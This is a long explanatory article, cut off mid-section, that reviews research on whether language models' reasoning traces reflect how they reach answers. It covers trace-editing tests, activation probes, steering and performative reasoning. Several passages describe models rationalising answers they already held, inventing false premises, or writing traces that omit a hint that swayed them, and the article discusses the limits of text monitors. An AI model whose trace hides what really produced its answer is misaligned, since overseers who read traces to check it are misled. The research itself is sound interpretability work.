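# Signs that a language model reasoned its way to an answer rather than justified one it already had

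## What would it mean for a model to have reasoned its way to an answer?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It turns every token so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers that each recompute them. The numbers at any point in the stack are the model's activations. Within a layer, components called attention heads let the computation at one token use the activations at earlier tokens, and weights set how much each earlier token contributes. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the stack again.

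A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take in one run through them. Writing steps down gets around this limit, because a token written at the end of one run is an input to the next. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model will typically write out the Pythagorean theorem, find a hypotenuse of 13 cm and add the three sides to get 30 cm.

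Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long trace before answering. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how they made one in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They gave a base model problems with known answers, had it write a trace and then an answer, and used a program to check the answer. Attempts that ended correctly earned a reward, and training made the token choices in those attempts more likely. The model was also rewarded for keeping to the format, but not for what the trace said. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, and its traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for DeepSeek-R1 the team added thousands of examples of conversational, human-sounding reasoning.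 The thoughtful tone of a trace is therefore partly something the developers trained in, regardless of how the trace affects the answer.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation to describe which qualities a reward for correct answers encourages in a reasoning trace. Relevance and accuracy usually help the trace reach the right answer, but being brief, being clear and revealing the answer early mostly do not.

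People still read traces as explanations. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that use traces, and counted 217 whose methods or safety arguments depend on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. Among 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did.

### Plausible, faithful, post-hoc

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two. They point to systems with a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations. These explanations will sound right, but nothing ties them to how the system decided. Barez and colleagues describe an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that part of the process was a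 kind of table lookup for "something near 36" plus "something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying.

A faithful trace need not record every internal operation. For Barez and colleagues it has to work as an idealised causal account, one that names the important factors and gets the relations between them right. They break this into four criteria:

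- causal relevance: replacing a step with its negation should change the answer;
- causal dependence: the conclusion should depend on the reasoning given;
- completeness: the text should include every critical factor;
- soundness: the steps should meet the normal standards of good reasoning.

They are inconsistent about soundness, listing it among the jointly necessary conditions but allowing that it is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly. It seems right not to require it, because a record of bad reasoning can still be accurate.

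*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses "post-hoc reasoning" to mean reasoning produced after the conclusion is already guaranteed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses "pre-committed answer" for an answer the model has before the trace begins. Rationalisation is the narrower case in which post-hoc reasoning is presented as the grounds for the answer. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) hypothesises that the model commits early to an answer suggested in the prompt and then generates a justification for it.

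Boppana and colleagues study performative reasoning, which is text that reads as deliberation while the model is already internally confident of its answer. It can start partway through a trace. A model might actually reason for forty lines, settle on an answer, and then appear to weigh the options for another sixty. Those last sixty lines would be performative, but the trace as a whole would not be post-hoc.

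Telling these cases apart usually takes more than reading the trace. One tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one piece of information, such as the coming answer, from a model's activations. To build theirs, Cox and colleagues average the activations recorded just before the trace over questions the model went on to answer "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract to get w = mean(yes) − mean(no). A new case scores high if its activations point along w. Such a detector is usually measured by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

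A good AUC shows that the activations predict the answer, but not that they cause it. Steering tests for causation by adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model writes and checking whether the answer changes. Forced answering cuts the trace short and makes the model answer immediately. A text monitor is a second language model that judges the trace by reading it, so it has no more information than a human reader.

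### Timing, dependence and disclosure

Asking whether a model "really reasoned" combines three questions. The first is about timing, or when the answer became fixed. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) ask this in *Therefore I am. I Think*, where theissue is whether a model thought before deciding or after. The second is about dependence, or whether the text helped to produce the answer. The third is about disclosure, or whether the text states what actually produced the answer.

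Suppose a model is asked when a train arrives if it leaves at 09:40 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. The options are (A) 11:55, (B) 12:05, (C) 12:15 and (D) 12:25. The model writes that two hours after 09:40 is 11:40, that another 35 minutes makes 12:15, and that the answer is C. It could have produced those same words in quite different ways.

| What happened | When did the answer become fixed? | Would altering the text change the answer? | Does the text give the real source? |
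|---|---|---|---|
| **Worked out.** No option stands out until 11:40 is on the page; the next step gives 12:15. | During the trace | Yes | Yes |
| **Known at sight.** The same two additions happen inside the layers before the first word, and the trace writes them out. | Before the trace | No | Yes |
| **Copied.** The user has pasted in a worksheet with "key: C" at the bottom, and the final answer comes straight from the key. | Before the trace | No | No |
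| **Copied by way of the text.** The key ensures that the trace will arrive at 12:15, and the final letter then follows from the trace. | Before the trace | Yes | No |
| **Nudged.** After 11:40 the model is torn between B and C, and a run of Cs earlier on the worksheet tips it. | During the trace | Yes | Only in part |

An answer can be settled beforehand and still depend on the text, as in the fourth row, because "settled" describes only what happens if nobody edits the text. Cox and colleagues found this combination on a task of spotting anachronisms, where deleting the trace changed at most a fifth of any model's answers but substituting a misleading one changed more than half. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, similarly found that a hint in the prompt can affect the answer through the trace even when the trace never mentions the hint.

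*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines related distinctions mathematically. Q is the prompt, T is the trace and Y is the answer. The trace is *sufficient* if the entropy H(Y | T) is low, meaning that someone who has read the trace has little uncertainty left about the answer. It is *complete* if I(Q; Y | T) is close to zero, meaning that the prompt would give that reader almost no further information about the answer. It is *necessary* if the answer depends causally on the trace. Establishing this requires changing T and observing Y, because transcripts alone are not enough.

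Of the three properties that Jia and colleagues describe as logically independent, only necessity is independent of the other two. By definition I(Q; Y | T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | Q, T), so it can never exceed H(Y | T), and if the trace determines the answer, the prompt can add no further information about it. The train trace ends by naming C, so by the formula alone it counts as complete even in the copied history, where it never mentions the key that decided the answer. A trace can therefore predict an answer well without naming the answer's source. The two measurements can still disagree in practice, because Jia and colleagues take the entropy from an outside model and test completeness by blocking the answer's direct access to the prompt.

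There is also no single agreed test. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work by Parcalabescu and Frank in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data.

### Can a trace be faithful if the answer does not depend on it?

The "known at sight" row is the contested one. In *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that much of the research tests a single causal picture, question → trace → answer, and uses "faithfulness" to mean that the answer is a function of the trace alone. On this argument, that property is neither necessary nor sufficient for the trace to reflect the actual reasoning, which is what people care about.

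A trace can be an accurate transcript of the reasoning even if the answer doesn't depend on it, because one earlier process may produce both, as in trace ← reasoning → answer. Dependence is also not sufficient for accuracy, because the answer can depend on the text in a way that isn't apparent. For example, a trace might appear to argue that the answer is A because of B, while its choice of words carries a hidden argument that the answer is A because of C. The answer would then depend entirely on the trace, but a reader would still come away with the wrong reason.

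Lanham and colleagues, whose experiments nostalgebraist criticises, agree that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning which isn't post-hoc can be unfaithful. They still test whether the answer depends on the trace, because a trace that affects the answer has fewer ways of being unfaithful. Barez and colleagues and Jia and colleagues go further and make this dependence part of the definition of faithfulness. Under their definitions, a trace is unfaithful if the model already knew the answer at sight, however accurate the trace is.

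This is partly a dispute about a word. Testing whether the answer depends on the text is the right way to find out if the model reached its answer by writing, but such dependence is only indirect evidence that the text is a true account. The looser view has a practical drawback. A transcript that played no causal role may be accurate, but readers can't tell from the text alone. Confirming it would require looking inside the model, and nostalgebraist concedes that nobody yet fully knows how these models reach their conclusions.

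### Is it a fault to have the answer first?

In a thought experiment by nostalgebraist, you are a subject in a psychology study, and the experimenter asks which language people mostly speak in Paris. A machine takes over your voice, and you hear yourself explain that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control just before the last word. You could say "Italian", which is consistent with the explanation but false, or "French", which is true but would make you unfaithful on the dependence test because your reasons for saying it are missing from the explanation. Most people would want you to say "French". By the same reasoning, a model that already has the right answer but makes a mistake in its written steps should perhaps still give the right answer.

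Cox and colleagues argue that re-deriving an answer the model already represents with high confidence uses computation for little gain, and that a model that makes a mistake midway may do better to return to its first answer than to follow the mistake to its conclusion. This holds only when the first answer is right. When Cox and colleagues steered models towards wrong answers, the models invented false premises to fit those answers in some traces, and in others stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow.

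How much the order matters also depends on whether a reader can check the steps. Anyone can verify the two additions in the train example, and they support 12:15 however the model arrived at it. Barez and colleagues consider a harder example, in which a model reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data and explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation gives the doctor something to check, but it could also hide a systematic error. If another patient's resemblance to those cases is misleading, the model may give a wrong diagnosis with an equally plausible explanation.

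People leave things out of their explanations too, as nostalgebraist points out, so it may seem unfair to hold models to a higher standard. Barez and colleagues reply that people in critical roles are cross-examined against documents and other direct evidence, and that training can teach a model to keep an objective out of its text. They add that researchers can inspect a model's activations in a way that no one can inspect a person's thoughts. These are good reasons to verify traces, but not to give up on them. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, comes close to giving up on them when it advises against relying on traces even for debugging. Yet part of its own evidence is that edits to the trace caused large drops in accuracy on difficult benchmarks, which is hard to explain if the text had no effect on the answer.

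### Right answers without reasoning, and the reverse

A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A model that has memorized the answer or seen a leaked answer key does better, even if its written steps are bad. Barez and colleagues describe a trace for the triangle problem in which the model calculates the hypotenuse as 16 but later, without comment, adds 13 to the other two sides. This gives the correct perimeter of 30, whereas following the written steps would give 33.

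A model can just as easily reason its way to a wrong answer. Suppose the model in the train example writes that 11:40 plus 35 minutes is 12:05, and chooses B because of it. That answer is wrong, but the model reached it during the trace, the answer depends on the trace, and the trace shows exactly where it came from.

A reward for correct final answers cannot distinguish these cases individually, though it may do so on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2026) argues that such a reward can encourage correct reasoning. The intuition is that sound steps lead to right answers more often than unsound ones do. To check this, the paper introduces a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, which takes into account the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. This score catches the triangle trace but misses the copied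 train answer, where both additions are correct but neither affected the choice of C.

The same gap affects any proposed sign of genuine reasoning that researchers have checked only against correctness. Models are right more often on easy questions, and Boppana and colleagues found that the answers to these questions also tend to be readable from the activations almost from the start. A sign that picks out correct answers may therefore be picking out answers the model had already committed to.

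## Does the written reasoning affect the answer?

The direct way to find out whether an answer depends on a reasoning trace is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes too. Lanham and colleagues introduced the standard set of edits in 2023. They worked with a chat assistant of 175 billion parameters, whose traces averaged only four sentences. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions, sampled 100 traces per question, and altered the traces in four ways:

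- Truncation: they cut the trace after each sentence in turn, or before the first one, and made the model answer from what was left.
- Inserted mistakes: a second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the tested model wrote the rest of the trace from there.
- Filler: they replaced the whole trace with a row of dots.
- Paraphrase: a model that could not see the question reworded the opening of the trace, and the tested model carried on from the new wording.

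One question states that 30% of the people in an invented country own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly got 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not one of the answer options, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

One way to test for post-hoc reasoning is to cut the written reasoning short or insert a mistake into it, then see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues scored each task by how often these edits changed the answer, with 0 meaning they never did.

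| Questions | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Truncation score | Mistakes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Civil-service logic | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Sentence completion | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the logic questions, the written reasoning raised accuracy by about one point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except algebra. On sentence completion, it lowered accuracy. Written reasoning can therefore affect an answer without improving it, so a gain in accuracy is a poor measure of how much the answer depends on the reasoning.

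The other two edits tested whether a trace helps for reasons other than what it says. Replacing the trace with dots brought no gain in accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that extra tokens help only by giving the model more computation. Paraphrased traces led to about the same accuracy as the originals, so the exact wording probably doesn't carry a hidden code. In later work, Zaman and Srivastava used the filler edit as another test of whether the answer depends on the trace. They replaced the whole trace with a single "...", because repeated filler gave less reliable measurements, and counted the trace as faithful if the answer changed.

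Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent record of how the model reached its answers.

### When the model can manage without the trace

The differences between tasks may arise because a model relies on its trace when it cannot get the answer otherwise. Lanham and colleagues found some support for this by comparing models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier.

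Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, varied how much a model was likely to know by putting the same exam questions to four small open models in eight languages. These ranged from English to Yoruba, which has far less text online for a model to learn from. One of their edits replaced a single word of the trace with its opposite. On questions of knowledge, such as medicine or world religions, this shifted the probability of the model's answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. Among those that a model had answered in both languages, the edit changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. On mathematics and logic the counts were closer, at 73 and 40. That fits the explanation, since a model may recall a fact in English that it can't recall in Yoruba, but has to work out an algebra problem in any language.

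The comparison covers a selected set of outputs, because only 35% of the Yoruba outputs were valid, against 97% in English. Also, within a single language, the models' less confident answers did not depend on the trace any more than their other answers did, which is odd if not knowing the answer causes the dependence.

The trend with model size may not have lasted either. Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* planted four kinds of error in the traces of eleven OpenAI and Anthropic models, using 30 problems. The newest models scored 67–69% on following the planted error to its consequence, and the smallest scored 35–42%. However, the protocol told each model to give one answer that followed the corrupted reasoning and another worked out from scratch, so the newest models may have scored higher simply because they follow instructions better.

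### Chat models, reasoning models and distilled models

How often written reasoning changes a model's answer depends on the model's training as well as its knowledge. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after the trace. Distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger reasoning model's traces, changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned chat models and 24% for reasoning models.

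The choice of questions partly explains why reasoning models resemble chat models here. Apart from a set of graduate-level science questions, Lewis-Lim and colleagues mostly chose tasks, such as commonsense puzzles, where earlier work had found that traces hardly help. When the reasoning models changed an answer, they were more likely than the chat models to be correcting a wrong one.

A model might also consider several alternatives and return to its first choice, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore made each model answer after every reasoning step and tracked the probability of its final answer. For chat models, that probability stayed mostly flat, except on the science questions. For distilled models, it rose, often sharply at the last step. Of the two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B usually showed a flat probability, while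 QwQ-32B's varied even when its answer stayed the same.

The distilled models also started out less certain, so more was left to decide during the reasoning. Although they depended on the written reasoning, it could still omit what influenced their answers. When the prompt contained a misleading suggestion, the traces of two distilled models often moved them towards it with no acknowledgement of its influence.

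### Removing one step at a time

Cutting or corrupting a trace shows whether the text as a whole matters, but not which parts matter. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested individual sentences. They used only the models' outputs so that they could include closed commercial systems. They had each model think step by step. They then split its response into sentences, deleted one, and asked for the answer again with the question and the remaining sentences in the prompt. They define *necessity* as the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and *sufficiency* as the share that recover the answer when presented alone. Their overall score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

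The term "sufficiency" can mislead because other papers use it for a desirable property. In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), for instance, it means that the steps together fully support the conclusion. Basu and Chakraborty count high sufficiency against a trace, because it means that any one sentence alone would have been enough to reach the answer.

The researchers tested 16 models on up to six kinds of task: film-review sentiment, school mathematics, news topics, medical exams, common sense and science. Most combinations of model and task had between 133 and 500 questions, and four models completed all six tasks. The researchers also asked 100 questions per combination with no reasoning trace, and sorted the results into three modes.

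| Mode | Trace adds over 20 points of accuracy? | Necessity over 20%? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine reasoning | Yes | Yes | MiniMax-M2.5, film reviews: +69 points, 37% |
| Scaffolding | Yes | No | Kimi-K2.5, mathematics: +94 points, 1% |
| Decoration | No | No | DeepSeek-V3.2, film reviews: −1 point, 11% |

Removing a step from Claude Opus 4.6-R's reasoning changed its answer 1.7% of the time on 486 medical questions. At the other extreme, removing a step changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 88% of the time on both film reviews and mathematics. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning, which has little effect on the answer, and they attribute the difference between models to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

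Some of these numbers are hard to believe. A film review is either positive or negative, so random guessing would be right about half the time. Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% when asked directly, and 0% in a follow-up that tried the same wording again and two stricter ones. For o4-mini, a single step recovered the answer in 1.6% of cases, even though the prompt still contained the review. It's much more likely that the software failed to find an answer in the output than that these models can't tell a positive review from a negative one. If the software counts a missing answer as a changed one, the same fault would also inflate necessity. Basu and Chakraborty corrected one such error in how they extracted news topics, and Claude's necessity on that task fell from 73% to 3.5%.

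The conclusion about training is weak for a different reason. The two DeepSeek models in the "RL-trained" group are distilled models. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested one of them and also classed it as distilled. In their comparison, the models that had themselves gone through reinforcement learning were the ones that seldom changed their answers. Grok-4's developer has not disclosed how its reasoning mode was trained, and Basu and Chakraborty place it outside the group because of how it behaved, so it can't count as independent evidence.

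### Why an unneeded step proves little

Even with perfect answer extraction, low necessity would not show that a trace is idle. Suppose a theatre has 18 rows of 24 seats, 57 seats are broken, and a model has to say how many are usable. It can't do this without writing, so it writes:

1. 18 × 20 = 360.
2. 18 × 4 = 72.
3. 360 + 72 = 432.
4. 432 − 57 = 375.
5. Check: 375 + 57 = 432, so 375 is right.

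Suppose also that, when someone edits the trace and asks for an answer, the model gives the best candidate for a final total that it finds in the edited trace. Steps 4 and 5 both contain 375, so deleting any single step leaves the answer unchanged. Necessity is therefore 0 out of 5, although the model would have had no answer without the trace. Deleting steps 4 and 5 together would make it answer 432, which is wrong.

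Now suppose the model had not bothered with the check. Deleting step 4 would then change the answer, and necessity would be 1 out of 4, or 25%. If all its traces looked like this, the model would move from scaffolding to genuine reasoning just by not checking its work. (Some checks really are idle, as Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, argue, but this one would lower the score even if it were not.)

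A second problem with the example is that steps 1 to 3 count as unnecessary in both versions, even though the model needed 432 to write step 4. Deleting the earlier steps after step 4 is written makes no difference. Removing a step from a finished trace shows whether the model still needs it when it answers, but doesn't show what the step contributed to the sentences after it. Lanham and colleagues avoid this problem by inserting mistakes and having the model write the rest of the trace again.

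Two independent routes to an answer are enough to bring necessity to zero, as the theatre example shows. Basu and Chakraborty reject redundancy because they think it would require far more routes. They argue that if a model has k independent routes, removing one step can disrupt at most one of them, so necessity can be no higher than 1/k. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% on film reviews, which they take to imply at least 1,000 routes, an absurd number. But they have the inequality backwards. If necessity ≤ 1/k, then k ≤ 1/necessity, so 1,000 is the maximum. GPT-5.4 probably can classify a short review without step-by-step reasoning, but its accuracy without a trace would be better evidence of that than its necessity score.

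Their data may have an even simpler source of redundancy. Their example medical trace ends by naming the diagnosis and then the option, B. Their method discards sentences shorter than 15 characters, which would remove a bare "Answer: B" but not the diagnosis. A model that can still read the diagnosis can match it to an option, whichever other step is missing.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, designed their experiment to address these problems. They tested five reasoning models on competition mathematics and kept only questions that a model got right with a trace but wrong in at least four out of five attempts without one. They removed any step that gave the answer away by itself, and everything after the point where the model could already answer. Then they removed further steps for as long as the model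 still got at least four out of five attempts right and the shortened trace was still something it might plausibly have written. The remaining steps averaged between 18% and 31% of the total, so the models could do without most of the steps even in traces they needed.

Reading the trace is a poor way to find the steps that matter. When Nikankin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort important steps from removable ones, it was right no more than 60% of the time. Probes on the models' activations were right at least 80% of the time, although the labels used to score them also came from a method that uses the model's internals.

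Truncation tests also have a redundancy problem. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 1,880 correct mathematics traces from four reasoning models and looked for the shortest opening after which the model, forced to answer, was right. On average, they could drop between 61% and 93% of the steps. In six of the eight combinations of model and test, the first step was enough for at least half of the traces. But their measure starts at one step, so it can't show whether the first step solved the problem or the model needed no steps. It also covers only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether models settle on wrong answers just as early.

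The required opening did get longer as problems got harder. For DeepSeek-R1, it averaged 1.6 steps on the easiest competition problems and 19 on the hardest. Zhai and colleagues argue that we should expect some redundancy, because a reward for correct answers doesn't penalize extra steps, and one more attempt or check might help.

### An edited trace is not the model's own

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied redundancy and the effects of editing in traces of three-digit addition. They used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and prepared 256 traces in a fixed format based on the model's usual one. A typical trace contains "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546", where 511 appears twice. The next sum changed to match in 9.4% of cases when they altered only the first copy, in 21.1% when they altered only the second, and in every case when they altered both.

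Across the steps Kang and colleagues tested, changing one number altered what the model wrote next in the expected way 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise wrote the original. They conclude that some steps compute while others justify. Their probability measurements suggest that a single step often does some of each, with the model giving appreciable probability to both the altered and the original number.

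They then let the model continue freely after an error, and sorted 60 of the results by hand. In 73%, the model corrected the error, and in 3% it followed the error to a wrong total. In another 10%, it added an odd step that brought it back to the right total. After "252 + 175 = 252 + 500", for example, it wrote "− 325". In the remaining 13%, it reached a wrong total but then stated the right one.

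Those last two groups look like justification of an answer the model already had. The corrections could be either reasoning or justification, since a model could catch the mistake by checking its working or by already having the correct total. This is a flaw in the inserted-mistake test, because a model that corrects the error ends with its original answer, as does one that doesn't use the trace, and Lanham and colleagues' score can't distinguish them.

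Kang and colleagues suspected that altering a number in the trace also makes the model shift its attention weights to other tokens. To test this, they recorded the weights from unedited sums and imposed them on the edited ones. For the second addition in the trace, the model then followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the weights could change. Imposing weights from other edited sums gave 14.7%, so freezing the weights does not by itself explain the rise. That step may therefore matter much more in an unedited trace than the ordinary editing test suggests. These results come from one easy task, which the researchers chose because the model might manage it without a trace.

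A changed answer shows that the text can influence the model, but not that the original text produced the original answer. In Cox and colleagues' anachronism task, for example, misleading traces overturned many answers that stayed the same when the trace was deleted.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) propose using only text the model would write itself. They sample many continuations from the same point, select those with the property of interest, and compare where they lead. In decision-making tasks, hand-made edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. The paper also points out that a model may restate a deleted step. If step 3 were deleted and the theatre model could keep writing, it would probably add 360 and 72 again and still arrive at 375, because it needed that step to reach the answer.

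## When does the model settle on its answer?

Editing a trace shows whether the answer depends on the text, but not when the model settled on that answer. To find out when, researchers try to predict the final answer at some point before or during the trace, either by forcing the model to answer immediately or by training a probe on its activations. If the prediction matches the final answer before the first word of the trace, the trace may be post-hoc. If it starts to match halfway through, the second half may be performative. Both conclusions are tentative, because a probe may be able to predict an answer before the model has settled on it.

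### Before the first word

Cox and colleagues gave five chat models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the activations at the final colon, just before the trace begins. From 500 questions per task, they computed the probe direction w as the average activation for "yes" minus the average for "no", then used it to score another 500.

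The two options appeared as A and B in random order, so the probe could not succeed by detecting a preference for one letter. The AUC measures how well the activations predict the model's own answer, not whether that answer is correct.

| Task | AUC before the trace, range over five models | Answers that changed when dots replaced the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% |
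| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% |

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. These scores are probably slightly inflated, since the team seems to have picked the best layer using the test questions. The AUC was lowest on logical deduction, the task where writing a trace helped most. Writing one raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, the largest model, from 65% to 90%. This fits the natural explanation that the models reach the logic answers while writing the trace and reach most of the others before they start.

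Individual models don't always fit this pattern. For Gemma 2 9B on sports, the probe had an AUC of 0.956, yet removing the trace changed 52% of the answers. A probe can evidently predict an answer that the model still needs its trace to reach. For Qwen 2.5 3B on logic, the probe's AUC was only 0.69, but removing the trace changed none of the 50 answers tested. Forcing an answer without the trace lets the model compute over a few more tokens, while this probe compares one token's activations with a single direction. A low AUC is therefore weak evidence that the model has no answer yet.

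To test whether w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it along w towards the other answer at every token it wrote. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model so much that it guesses, and guessing between two options would change about half its answers. So they repeated the experiment with random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. Pushing along w changed more answers than the random pushes in every combination. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes affected them less.

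A second model, GPT-5-mini, then sorted the traces that ended in a wrong answer. In one with an invented premise, the model stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a false sentence about him seem plausible. In one whose conclusion did not follow, the model repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement that they were. In both, the model seems to be defending an answer it already had. But among 200 of these traces that GPT-5-mini re-judged as a consistency check, its original labels put only 47 in the invented-premise group and 40 in the group whose conclusion did not follow. It had labeled 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them, which looks more like confusion than the defense of an answer.

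The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore have changed the last few tokens without changing any earlier decision. Stopping the steering just before the answer would help to distinguish these two effects, but they left that for later work.

Their result may not carry over to reasoning models. In the one they tried, GPT-OSS-20B, the AUC passed 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task steering changed hardly more answers than random pushes did. They suggest that reasoning models settle most answers while writing, but this kind of steering may also not work well on them.

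Another way to look for an early answer is to use a lens, which converts activations from a model's intermediate layers into the words they would predict. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, applied two lenses to Gemma-3-4B-it, a small chat model. Before the model had written any reasoning, the correct answer was already the top word for 89–92% of questions that needed one fact and 39–63% of those that needed several steps. Wrong candidates were the top word at most 5% of the time. On puzzles about putting things in order, however, the answer appeared only as the model wrote its final steps. The experiment covers only questions that the model answered correctly, so it can't show whether the model settles on wrong answers as early.

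### Following the answer through the trace

Boppana and colleagues studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-120B. They used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. At many points in each trace, they compared three predictions of the model's final choice:

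- an attention probe, which pools the activations of all the tokens so far and learns which of them to weight most;
- forced answering, with a choice of the four letters;
- a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could also reply that it couldn't tell yet.

The pooling was necessary. Ordinary probes that used one token's activations did hardly better than chance, probably because no single token reliably encodes the answer throughout a long trace.

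On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues quantified this by plotting accuracy against position in the trace, smoothing the curves, and averaging the difference in slope between the monitor and each of the other methods. They call the result the performativity rate.

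| Model | Comparison | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Probe and monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Forced answer and monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Probe and monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Forced answer and monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The rate is the difference between the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy over the length of the trace, so a rate of 0.417 does not mean that 41.7% of the text is performative. If the probe is right 90% of the time throughout while the monitor climbs steadily from 50% to 90%, the rate is 0.4. If the monitor instead stays at 50% until the end, the text reveals even less, but the rate is zero because both slopes are zero. A cautious monitor would also lag behind a fully open trace, since it could decline to name an option until the text was explicit.

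In the same work, the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90% in 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux. On one question, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave option B over 90% confidence as soon as the prompt ended, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. Most of the text in the MMLU-Redux traces also seems unnecessary for getting the right answer, since stopping each trace when the probe reached 95% confidence would have saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

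The answer was also easier to predict early in larger models. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux with four distilled models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For the smallest, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. Results for the 7, 14 and 32-billion-parameter models were similar, and the probe was much more accurate at the start for the full DeepSeek-R1 than for any of them. This is probably because larger models can answer more of the questions without reasoning. But the smaller models were also trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces, so size isn't the only difference. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that distilled models change their answers during a trace far more often than other reasoning models, which could explain part of the pattern.

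### The largest jump in confidence

Instead of comparing average curves, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which each trace settles. They cut the trace after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded the probability p of its leading answer. If pᵢ is that probability after sentence i, the change at sentence i is Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. The commitment boundary i* is the sentence with the largest change:

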